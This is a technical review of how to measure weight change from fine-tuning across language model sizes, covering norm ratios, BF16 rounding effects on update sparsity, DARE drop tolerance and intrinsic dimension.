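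### Combining matrices into one number

A global ratio treats all the weights as one long list and divides the norm of the whole update by the norm of all the pretrained weights. One can also compute the ratio for each matrix and average the results, or report the ratios separately as a per-layer profile. In the example below, a small and a large model each have three groups of weights.

| Group | Small model: norm | Update | Ratio | Large model: norm | Update | Ratio |
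|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 30 | 0.3 | 1.0% | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0% |
| Attention | 40 | 0.8 | 2.0% | 80 | 4.0 | 5.0% |
| Feed-forward | 120 | 3.6 | 3.0% | 240 | 3.6 | 1.5% |
| Global ratio | 130 | 3.7 | 2.8% | 260 | 5.4 | 2.1% |
| Mean of ratios | | | 2.0% | | | 2.5% |

The large model changed about a quarter less by the global ratio but a quarter more by the mean of ratios. The two measures disagree because, when the layer types are measured separately, attention changed more in the large model and the feed-forward matrices changed less.

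The square of the global ratio is a weighted average of the groups' squared ratios, where each group's weight is its share of the total squared norm. The feed-forward group dominates this average because it has 85% of the total in both models. The mean of ratios instead counts every matrix equally, however few parameters it has.

Absolute norms can be even more misleading. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, the embeddings and output matrix had the largest updates during continued pretraining, with norms reaching 28.6, compared with a median of 0.891 over all components. But those matrices are also the largest. In Qwen2.5-3B, the paper's target model, the embedding has about 74 times as many entries as a square attention matrix. If every entry moved by the same amount, the embedding's update would have 8.6 times the norm of the attention matrix's update.

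The paper also finds that, across components, the changes from continued pretraining and those from supervised fine-tuning have a correlation close to 1, and infers that fine-tuning consolidated the earlier changes. But large matrices tend to have large update norms at both stages, which would produce a high correlation even if the updates pointed in unrelated directions.

### The embeddings' share

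An embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token. Its size grows in proportion to width, while most other matrices grow with the square of width, so embeddings usually take up a smaller share of a larger model. The shares below follow from the published configurations and count both the input embedding and the output matrix.

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Embedding parameters | All parameters | Share |
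|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 525 million | 1.61 billion | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128,256 | 3,072 | 394 million (one shared matrix) | 3.21 billion | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 1,051 million | 8.03 billion | 13% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32,000 | 5,120 | 328 million | 13.0 billion | 2.5% |

Embeddings make up nearly the same share of parameters in the 3B and 8B models, because the 3B model uses a single matrix for input and output. Much of the drop in share at 13B comes from that older model's smaller vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, its share would be 9.4%.

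Unlike other weights, a row of the input embedding matrix receives a gradient only when its token appears in the fine-tuning data. The rows of absent tokens don't change unless weight decay shrinks them, and a narrow fine-tuning set may leave most of the vocabulary unused. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, however, every row receives a gradient because every row affects the predicted probabilities.

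Suppose that only a fifth of the vocabulary appears in the fine-tuning data, that the input embedding rows for the rest don't change, and that every other weight in the model changes by 2% of the typical weight in the blocks. If the input embedding's weights are the same size as the rest, the global ratio is 1.86% for OPEN-1B and 1.99% for Llama-2-13B. If they are three times as large, the ratios fall to 1.23% and 1.90%. The smaller model then appears to have changed a third less than the larger one, even though the blocks changed by 2% in both.

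So embeddings can also hide change in small models, which would bias the comparison against the usual finding that large models change less. The share of untouched weights, 13% in the small model and 1% in the large one, would likewise understate how much the small model changed. Reporting the embeddings separately from the blocks avoids both problems.

### More layers, less change in each

In a deeper model, each layer can change less while the output changes by the same amount. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* derives the scaling for a residual network, in which layer l adds its output to a running vector:

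x_{l+1} = x_l + α f(x_l; W_l).

Here α is a fixed multiplier and L is the number of layers. The derivation assumes that each step is small enough for a linear approximation and that the remaining layers don't amplify or shrink a change in the vector by a factor that depends on L. If every layer's weights change by a relative amount δ, each layer shifts the output by about αδ. In the worst case, all the shifts point the same way and add up to Lαδ, so δ must scale as 1/(Lα) to keep the total constant.

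If the shifts instead pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up to only √L αδ. The table shows how many times smaller each layer's relative change would be in a 128-layer model than in a 32-layer model with the same total change in output.

| Multiplier α | Shifts that point the same way | Shifts in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/√L | 2 | 1 (no fall) |

A global ratio, a mean of ratios and a per-layer profile would all fall by the same factor, because every layer's ratio falls.

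Standard Transformers have a multiplier of 1, but the running vector may grow with depth. If the layers' outputs point in unrelated directions, the vector's size grows as √L. The normalization before the output matrix divides by that size, which has the same effect on the final features as a multiplier of 1/√L, so the expected fall from 32 to 128 layers is at most twofold. Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as one over the number of trained blocks. This does not contradict the twofold limit, because they varied how many blocks of a given model they trained, which left the starting vector's size unchanged.

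### Layer profiles of Llama models from 3B to 13B

Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, but did most of their analysis on the 3B model. They measured relative changes layer by layer and found larger changes in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, especially in the gate matrices. A global ratio would not show this difference.

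The profile does not show which changes matter most, and Sun and colleagues say it is not a causal test. They also copied parts of the tuned model into the base model and measured how much instruction-following behaviour returned. They recovered more when they chose neurons by the effect of their up weights than by their gate weights, even though the gate matrices had changed more.

Comparing profiles across the three models requires matching layers by relative position, because layer 20 is 63% of the way through the 8B model but only halfway through the 13B model. To measure whether an instruction had taken effect inside the model, Sun and colleagues used the layer where steering worked best. This was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model (61% of the way through), layer 20 of 32 in the 8B model (63%) and layer 27 of 40 in the 13B model (68%).

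The 13B model also belongs to an older generation with a different design.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| Query heads | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Feed-forward width divided by model width | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Feed-forward share of block parameters | 75% | 81% | 67% |

The shared key and value heads affect a profile most. Each key matrix has 1,024 outputs in the two newer models and 5,120 in the 13B model. For updates of constant stable rank, the ratio falls as the matrix's smaller side grows, so it would be 2.2 times smaller in the 13B model than in the 3B model for key matrices, but only 1.3 times smaller for query matrices. This difference comes from the shape of the matrices, though it could be mistaken for a change in how large models adapt.

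The differences in feed-forward share have a smaller effect. If the feed-forward matrices changed by 3% and the attention matrices by 2% in all three models, and all weights were about the same size, a global ratio over the blocks would be 2.8%, 2.8% and 2.7%.

The 3B and 8B models are a better pair to compare, since they have the same vocabulary and the same number of key and value heads. For this pair, Wang's mean relative Frobenius change fell from 0.110 to 0.045. Going from 28 to 32 layers could reduce the ratio by at most an eighth under the worst-case rule. Going from width 3,072 to 4,096 would reduce it by another 13% if the random-matrix exponent of −1/2 applied. Together these effects would lower 0.110 only to about 0.083. Something else must explain the rest of the fall, such as different fine-tuning recipes, larger pretrained weights in the 8B model or a smaller change in its features.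 We cannot separate these causes using the weight ratios alone.

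## Can rounding and thresholds make a large model's weights look untouched?

Rounding can increase the number of weights that fine-tuning appears to leave unchanged. Computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding can erase a change that is small compared with the weight. Wider models need smaller changes to each weight to produce the same change in features, so rounding can erase more of them.

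### How BF16 hides small changes

BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually release models, keeps eight significant binary digits of each number. It has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so larger weights have wider gaps between neighbouring values. A weight that starts on one of these values rounds to a different one only if it changes by more than half the gap, or 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size. The gaps in the 32-bit format, FP32, are 65,536 times smaller.

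The table applies this to the three models from the earlier width example, in which fine-tuning changes aligned features equally. It assumes that the pretrained weights are in BF16, training uses FP32, and the developer rounds the result once at the end. The last column also assumes that weights and changes are normally distributed.

| Width | Typical weight, 1/√n | Half the gap | Typical change | Weights unchanged after rounding |
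|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 14% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 27% |
| 16,384 | 0.0078 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 46% |

A typical change to a weight of typical size shows up at width 1,024 but not at width 16,384. The widest model still shows a change in just over half of its weights because many are much smaller than typical, and even tiny changes to them show up. Among weights of at least typical size, the share that appear unchanged rises with width from 28% to 82%.

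The share of BF16 weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged depends mainly on the typical change divided by the typical weight, which is the relative Frobenius change. The share therefore also depends on width, learning rate and pretraining recipe, as the relative Frobenius change does.

### Rounding at every step

Some training software keeps an FP32 copy of the weights, called master weights, and rounds to BF16 only when it runs or saves the model. Small steps then add up in the copy until they cross a rounding boundary. Other software applies each step directly to BF16 weights, and any step smaller than half the gap between neighboring BF16 values is lost.

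A BF16 weight of 1/32 never moves under steps of 10⁻⁵, however long training lasts, because half the gap to the next BF16 value is 12 times the step, so each update is rounded away. With an FP32 copy of the weight, the 782 coherent steps considered earlier would move it by 32 gaps.

Because rounding discards small updates at each step, the learning rate determines which weights can move. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, only weights smaller than about 0.004 can move. The next table gives the share of weights that rounding would freeze under the three learning-rate conventions discussed earlier, assuming every step is the size of the learning rate.

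| Convention | Rate at width 16,384 | Frozen at width 1,024 | Frozen at width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 62% |
| 1/√n | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 90% |
| 1/n | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 98% |

The wider model would appear to change more if all sizes used the same learning rate, but it would appear almost untouched under the 1/n rule, which keeps aligned feature change constant.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf) reports that 77–98% of weights never changed in its first fine-tuning runs, which kept the weights in BF16. In later runs with FP32 weights and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, at most about 0.001% stayed the same. At that learning rate, a full-size step can change a BF16 weight only if the weight's magnitude is below 0.0078. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky,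 2026) gives a median weight magnitude of 0.0114 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of Altaf's two models, so rounding would keep more than half of that model's weights from changing.

Two other papers, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) and *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), concern the same loss in reinforcement learning and in models that control robots. The share of BF16 weights that move grows with the learning rate, as Chen and colleagues point out, so developers who tune the rate may unknowingly make up for some of the lost updates by choosing a higher one.

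### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scored answers, often ones the model wrote itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6–15% in supervised fine-tuning. They also observed that larger models in a family tend to have more unchanged weights, but noted that the training settings were not always available.

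Two BF16 weights counted as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻⁵. An appendix repeats the count with stricter tolerances. KTO and GRPO, in the last two rows, are other training algorithms.

| Model after training | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 76.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 87.6% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8% | 73.1% | 96.0% |
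| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

The highest share of unchanged weights in the study, 96% for Eurus, drops to 72% under the strictest tolerance. The choice of tolerance also affects the comparison between sizes. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 18.6% of the 8B Tülu model's weights changed, compared with 4.8% of the 70B model's, a ratio of 3.9. With 10⁻⁸, the shares are 24.0% and 12.4%, a ratio of 1.9.

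The learning rates could account for the remaining factor. In *Tulu 3*, the 70B model had a lower learning rate and slightly more steps than the 8B model, so each of its weights should move 0.44 to 0.49 times as far. When only the smallest weights show a change after rounding, the share of weights that change is roughly proportional to the distance moved. If typical weights are equally large in both models, the 8B model's share of 24.0% predicts 11–12% for the 70B model, close to the measured 12.4%. But the 70B run may have used a larger batch size. In that case the prediction is 6–8%, and the larger model's weights moved more than expected.

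Mukherjee and colleagues instead conjecture that RL changes few weights because it trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability, so little adjustment is needed. As evidence, they report that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. These comparisons isolate the effect of the data only if the learning rates, the number of steps and the sizes of the starting weights also match.

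### Precision as an explanation

Miahi and Belilovsky tested whether unchanged weights had received any training signal. They trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5B to 7B parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same BF16 value. They estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to reach the next BF16 value.

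In a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that kept an FP32 copy of the weights, more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step while accuracy on held-out problems rose steadily. *AuroraRL* (2026), which compares consecutive checkpoints during RL, reports a similar figure. Of the parameters that changed in FP32 during one step, only 1.27% also changed in BF16.

In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, about 99% of weights were unchanged at every model size from 0.5B to 7B, with no trend at equal learning rates. A share so close to 100% leaves little room for differences between sizes, and the share after one step may not predict the share after a whole run. The 7B Qwen model is also four times as wide as the 0.5B model, so under the 1/√n assumption its typical weight should be half as large, but its median weight is only 13% smaller (0.0099 against 0.0114). Rounding may therefore affect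 real models of different widths more equally than the worked example suggests.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate and found that most of the sparsity disappeared. They also compared released models, using a test that detects any change in a BF16 value. After RL, the unchanged share was 36–54% in five versions of a 1.5B model, 62–80% in models of 4B to 14B, and 92% in a 30B model. The share rises with model size, but the training recipes also differ, and one of the 1.5B versions trained for more than 3,000 steps. The 30B model is a mixture of experts with a width of 2,048, half that of the 8B models, so greater width cannot explain its high share.

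Zhu and colleagues argue that RL consistently favours certain weights, while rounding hides the weaker changes elsewhere. They do not regard rounding as the root cause, noting that their training software accumulates gradients in FP32. Five RL runs on the same 1.5B model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In the query matrix of one block, two runs both changed 58% of the weights that either one changed, compared with 43% expected by chance. They then altered two layers of another model with rotations and reorderings that preserved its outputs, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

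Rounding could also produce much of this pattern. Every run from the same pretrained model starts with the same small weights, and rounding is least likely to erase changes to those weights. Zhu and colleagues find that visible changes fall on small weights more often than expected by chance. Rotating a matrix makes different weights small, so it would reduce the overlap under either explanation. The same objection applies to Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that runs with two different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% by chance. A better baseline would add random updates to the same pretrained weights, round the results and measure how much the sets of changed weights overlap.

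Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained models while freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. With DPO, the average test score was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for full training, which suggests that the frozen weights did not need to change for these tasks. The two versions' weights all agreed to within 10⁻⁴. But at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ over about 2,120 steps, a weight pushed in random directions would move only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so many weights probably stayed within 10⁻⁴ of their starting values anyway.

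Rounding also complicates their finding that the sparse updates are nearly full rank, because rounding errors add many weak directions to an update. Altaf simulated these errors for released models and measured the share of directions in each update that were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. In most models, the share was 91–100%. It was only 13% in the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, where 39% of the entries were exactly zero, and 3% in the RL stage, where 52% were.

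### Fixed thresholds and relative change per weight

A fixed threshold makes wider models appear to change less, even without rounding. Suppose the three models in the width example store their weights in FP32, so that virtually every weight changes. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ would count 2%, 8% and 32% of the weights as unchanged when width rises from 1,024 to 16,384. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the shares would be 0.2%, 0.8% and 3.3%.

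*TopoTuner* uses a threshold of 10⁻⁶. If a BF16 weight's magnitude is above about 0.00024, any change that survives rounding exceeds this threshold, so the count of changed weights is close to that of an exact comparison and mostly reflects rounding. In FP32, the count would reflect only the threshold. *TopoTuner* also reports that LoRA can change at most 39.57% of attention-projection parameters. But LoRA's update alters nearly every entry of each matrix it adapts, so only a threshold, rounding or matrices without an adapter could make the share that low.

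*TopoTuner* uses the average of relative changes per weight as a baseline for choosing which matrices to freeze. This average can depend almost entirely on a single weight close to zero. Suppose 999 weights of size 0.02 and one of size 10⁻⁷ all move by 0.0002. The relative change is 1% for each of the first 999 and 200,000% for the last, so the average over all 1,000 is about 201%.

Normally distributed weights always include some near zero. Weights between a hundredth and a thousandth of the typical size contribute about as much to the average relative change as those between a tenth and a hundredth, even though there are only a tenth as many of them. The average has no finite expected value, so it doesn't converge as the matrix grows. In about one in ten 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the smallest weight alone contributes more than a third of the total.

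Larger matrices also contain weights closer to zero, which raises the average by about 40% from width 1,024 to 16,384, so the measure in the width example would typically fall by a factor of about 2.8 instead of 4. Dividing the average absolute change by the average absolute weight avoids these problems, because no single small weight can dominate the result.

### Checks for a count of changed weights

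A researcher who controls the training run can keep the weights in FP32 and save them in FP32 both before and after fine-tuning. Altaf recommends then checking what share of the weights stayed exactly the same. If that share is near zero, rounding did not erase the update. The share then doesn't help compare models of different sizes, because it will be near zero for all of them.

For released BF16 models, comparing the stored values exactly is better than using a fixed tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵, for example, would miss a weight that doubled from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Zhu and colleagues' test is equivalent to an exact comparison, because it treats two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1% of the larger one, and distinct BF16 values always differ by more than 0.39%.

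The researcher should also confirm that one model descends from the other. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B base model was not the parent of the supervised version. The weights of those two models had a cosine similarity of 0.00, whereas the supervised version and its actual parent, an intermediate version, had a similarity of 0.995. A count of changed weights between the wrong pair would include nearly every weight.

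A random baseline can show whether the count of unchanged weights reflects anything beyond the update's norm. For each matrix, the researcher adds a random update with the same Frobenius norm as the real one, rounds the result to BF16 and counts the unchanged weights. If the real update leaves 88% unchanged and the random one 87%, the norm and the number format explain almost all of the count. If the random update leaves only 60% unchanged, the real update is concentrated in fewer weights. Comparing that difference across model sizes still requires matched learning rates and numbers of steps, or a sweep of learning rates at each size.

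## Do drop tolerance and low intrinsic dimension show that larger models change less?

Larger models tolerate the deletion of more of their fine-tuning update, and they can learn a task with fewer trained parameters. Both findings suggest that larger models need to change less, but neither is clear evidence of it. The first is partly a result of averaging over more inputs, and the second concerns how many directions training has to search, not how far the weights move.

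### Deleting most of an update

Yu and colleagues' deletion method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each entry of the update to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p). At p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain and each is ten times as large, so the update has the same effect on average.

They applied it to published fine-tunes of LLaMA, Llama 2 and Code Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and to two much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa. They raised the drop rate in steps of 0.1 up to 0.9, then tested 0.99. At 0.9, most models performed nearly as well as they did with nothing dropped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, WizardMath-70B still did well at 0.99, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. WizardLM-70B, which follows general instructions, was an exception to the trend because its AlpacaEval score fell sharply at 0.9.

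At a drop rate p of 0.9, DARE deletes 9 entries for each one it keeps, and at 0.99 it deletes 99. This ratio, p/(1−p), determines how much noise the deletion adds.

### How width averages out the noise

Fine-tuning changes one output of a layer by the sum of ΔW_j x_j over its n inputs. DARE multiplies each term by 1/(1−p) with probability 1−p and by zero otherwise. The multiplier has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1/(1−p), so its variance is 1/(1−p) − 1 = p/(1−p). The deletions are independent, so the variances add up:

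**noise variance = p/(1−p) × sum of (ΔW_j x_j)².**

*DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same variance and proves that the noise is unlikely to exceed a bound that grows at the same rate with p.

Suppose every input has size 1 and the update is fully aligned, with entries of size 1/n that all push the output in the same direction. The n terms add up to 1 at any width. Their squares add up to n × 1/n² = 1/n, so the noise variance falls as the model widens.

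| Width | Drop rate | Deletion ratio | Noise as a share of the fine-tuning change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 9 | 4.7% |
| 8,192 | 0.90 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.947 | 18 | 4.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | 99 | 15.5% |
| 8,192 | 0.99 | 99 | 11.0% |

A model twice as wide can tolerate twice the deletion ratio, so a limit of 0.90 at width 4,096 becomes about 0.95 at width 8,192, even though fine-tuning changed the features equally. The tolerated deletion ratio is therefore expected to grow with width with an exponent of 1, or a smaller exponent if alignment is partial. If the alignment exponent is 0.75, within the range that Everett and colleagues measured for whole layers, the limit rises only from 0.90 to 0.93.

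Deletion in effect adds a random matrix whose Frobenius norm is √(p/(1−p)) times the update's. Drop tolerance therefore largely measures relative Frobenius change, and it depends on the learning rate in the same way. If the update's entries were the same size at both widths, the noise would grow as √n, so the wider model should tolerate less deletion.

### How much of the size trend is left

The three WizardMath models have widths of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192. If the 7B model's limit was exactly 0.90, averaging would raise the 70B model's limit to 0.947, and reaching 0.99 would require the deletion ratio to rise by a further factor of 5.5. If the 7B model's limit was 0.98, averaging alone would be enough. We cannot tell these cases apart from the drop rates that Yu and colleagues chose.

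Deng and colleagues narrow the range by showing that WizardMath-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.9% to 47.1% at a drop rate of 0.95 and to zero at 0.99. If we take 0.95 as the limit, averaging predicts a limit of 0.974 for the 70B model. Reaching 0.99 would require a deletion ratio 2.6 times higher still, which means noise 1.6 times smaller than width alone would give.

A somewhat lower learning rate for the 70B model could explain that factor. For an aligned update, the 1/n rule halves the learning rate when the width doubles. Using 0.31 times the smaller model's learning rate, instead of 0.5 times, would reduce the noise by the remaining factor of 1.6. The ratio in *Tulu 3* was 0.4. But the update could also be smaller because the 70B model needed less change, and the deletion test gives the same result in both cases.

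Deng and colleagues compared a wider range of sizes, using models trained on MetaMath, another set of mathematics problems. At a drop rate of 0.95, a 7B model of width 4,096 kept 89% of its accuracy, while a 0.5B Qwen2 model of width 896 scored zero. By the formula, the smaller model has as much noise at 0.95 as the 7B model would have at 0.989, and the 7B model also scored zero at 0.99. Width can therefore account for the whole difference, although the two models come from different families and had different training.

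### Tolerance at a fixed size

Models of the same size can differ far more than this. Deng and colleagues report the average size of the update's entries in four 7B mathematics models with a Llama 2 architecture. Multiplying that average by √(p/(1−p)) gives a rough estimate of the noise that deletion adds to each weight.

| Model | Average update entry | Drop rate | Noise per weight | Accuracy kept | Next drop rate tested | Noise per weight | Accuracy kept |
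|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 0.00040 | 0.95 | 0.0017 | 86% | 0.99 | 0.0040 | 0% |
| MetaMath-7B | 0.00072 | 0.95 | 0.0031 | 89% | 0.99 | 0.0072 | 0% |
| Abel-7B | 0.00073 | 0.95 | 0.0032 | 64% | 0.99 | 0.0073 | 0% |
| MetaMath-llema-7B | 0.017 | 0.10 | 0.0057 | 79% | 0.30 | 0.0111 | 0% |

The last model's training included a large mathematics corpus, so its weights had moved much further. Deleting 10% of its update did about as much harm as deleting 95% of the others'. The noise per weight in the fourth column varies only about threefold, although the drop rates range from 0.10 to 0.95. Factors other than the size of the noise also matter, since MetaMath-7B kept 89% of its accuracy and Abel-7B kept 64% with almost equal noise.

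A similar difference might explain the WizardLM exception. At 13B, the middle 80% of WizardLM's update entries lie within 0.0016 of zero, compared with 0.0006 for WizardMath, so the same drop rate adds about 2.7 times as much noise. If the 70B versions differ in the same way, WizardLM should fail at a lower drop rate than WizardMath, whether or not its task is harder.

Deng and colleagues also found two ways to raise tolerance without changing the model's size. One is to multiply the remaining entries by less than 1/(1−p), which shrinks the intended update and the noise by the same factor. For BERT at a drop rate of 0.99, the multipliers that disturbed the outputs least were about 56 and 30 on two tasks, instead of 100. With a multiplier tuned on validation data, accuracy rose from zero to 35.6% for WizardMath-7B at 0.99 and from zero to 30.7% for the small Qwen2 model at 0.95. The remaining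 entries still carried much of what the models had learned, but noise had masked it at the full multiplier.

The other method penalizes distance from the pretrained weights during fine-tuning. With a suitable penalty, the 0.5B Qwen2 model maintained its performance at a drop rate of 0.99, the same rate that WizardMath-70B tolerated with 140 times as many parameters. Drop tolerance alone is therefore weak evidence of a model's size or of how much its pretrained abilities contribute.

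### Does fine-tuning only unlock abilities?

Yu and colleagues base their conclusion that fine-tuning mainly unlocks existing abilities on two contrasts. The first is that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters much less than continued pretraining does. WizardCoder-Python-13B, for example, was fine-tuned from a Code Llama model, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most of WizardCoder's parameters differ from Code Llama's by no more than 0.0002, but many differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Deleting 10% of the larger update, measured from Llama 2, cut the model's HumanEval score from 63.4 to zero.

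The noise formula predicts this kind of failure, because deleting 10% of the larger update adds about seven times as much noise per weight as deleting 99% of the smaller one. Both updates produce the same fine-tuned model, with the same programming ability, and differ only in which starting model is subtracted from it. The failure therefore shows that the weights moved a long way during continued pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the later fine-tuning added anything new.

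The other contrast is between deleting parts of the update and deleting parts of the fine-tuned weights themselves. When Yu and colleagues removed 10% of WizardMath-13B's weights, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.2% to 0.4%, which they take as confirmation that the knowledge lies in the pretrained model. But deleting 10% of any matrix and rescaling the rest adds noise equal to a third of a typical weight. If a typical weight is 0.02, the noise is about 0.007, within the range where the 7B models in the table scored zero. A small update that created an entirely new ability would produce the same contrast, because the ability would still depend on the rest of the network.

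Another measurement in the same paper suggests that the update is not a small change, even though its entries are small. Yu and colleagues compared the features of WizardMath-7B before and after deletion, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. When they deleted 90% of the update, the similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling but fell to about 0.68 without it.

A model that keeps only a tenth of its fine-tuning update, without rescaling, is close to the pretrained model. The low similarity therefore suggests that the tiny changes full fine-tuning made to individual weights added up to a large change in the direction of the features. If the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of 0.68 means that they differ by about 80% of their length.

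The deletion results support the narrower claim that an update's effect is spread over many entries, most of which are individually dispensable. This holds at every size Yu and colleagues tested. The claim is only about how the update stores a change, and both a new mechanism and a strengthened old one could be stored that way.

### Counting the directions a task needs

Intrinsic dimension approaches the question from the number of parameters that training needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze the pretrained weights and trained a short list of d numbers. A fixed random projection turned the list into an update for the whole model:

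weights = pretrained weights + P(d trained numbers).

With d = 200, training can only reach points in a random 200-dimensional slice of the weight space. They repeated the training with different values of d and recorded the smallest value that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%. In a second, layer-aware version, some of the d numbers set the strength of the update in each layer.

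The main experiments covered two tasks, which involve judging whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000. For each model and task, the experiments tested 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates tried at each value.

| Model | Approximate parameters | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-aware |
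|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The larger model of each pair usually needs fewer numbers, by a factor of 1.2 to 6.7, but with the plain method BERT-Large needs more than BERT-Base on MRPC. RoBERTa-Base has about a third as many parameters as BERT-Large, yet it needs fewer numbers in three of the four columns and the same number in the other. RoBERTa has a similar design to BERT but was pretrained more extensively.

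Aghajanyan and colleagues then measured released models from eight families and found that intrinsic dimension generally fell as parameter count rose. They note that they would ideally have used one pretraining method at many sizes, but they lacked the resources. The families differ in data and training objective, so the trend combines the effects of size with those of better pretraining.

In their other experiment, they trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks along the way. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily on all six, although the number of parameters never changed. It was also higher for harder tasks throughout. The steady fall is good evidence that pretraining makes later tasks easier to specify. A larger model may have a lower intrinsic dimension simply because it has learned more by the end of pretraining.

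### Moving targets, head starts and tuning

The 90% rule sets a different target for each model. Suppose two models both score 68% before they learn anything because they always give the more common answer. If full fine-tuning brings the smaller one to 85%, its target is 76.5%, which requires half of the gain. If the larger one reaches 92%, its target is 82.8%, which requires 62% of the gain. In this example, the rule makes the task harder for the larger model, so the true trend could be stronger than the reported one.

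A head start has the opposite effect, because a model that already scores above 90% of its final result has an intrinsic dimension of zero by definition. This is a minor concern for Aghajanyan and colleagues' tasks, because each model began with a randomly initialized classifier and could not yet give meaningful answers. It matters much more for modern chat models, which can often do the task before fine-tuning.

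Learning-rate tuning can shift the results in either direction. Each trained number moves weights throughout the model, so the best learning rate depends on d, on the model and on how the projection is scaled. If none of the four rates suits a run, it fails and the measured dimension is too high. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds. When comparing model families, they searched further over learning rates because the models needed very different ones. A model that trains well over a wide range of rates would look lower-dimensional than one that needs careful tuning.

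### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, extend the idea to current models. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the two strongest singular directions of each pretrained matrix, combines them through fixed random matrices and trains only the weights of that combination. Several matrices can share these weights, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one. The team trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics problems, mostly with GRPO, and tried seven learning rates at each update size.

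Training 13 parameters (26 bytes in BF16) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues also report that larger Qwen2.5 models need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, and suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful of trained ones for many tasks.

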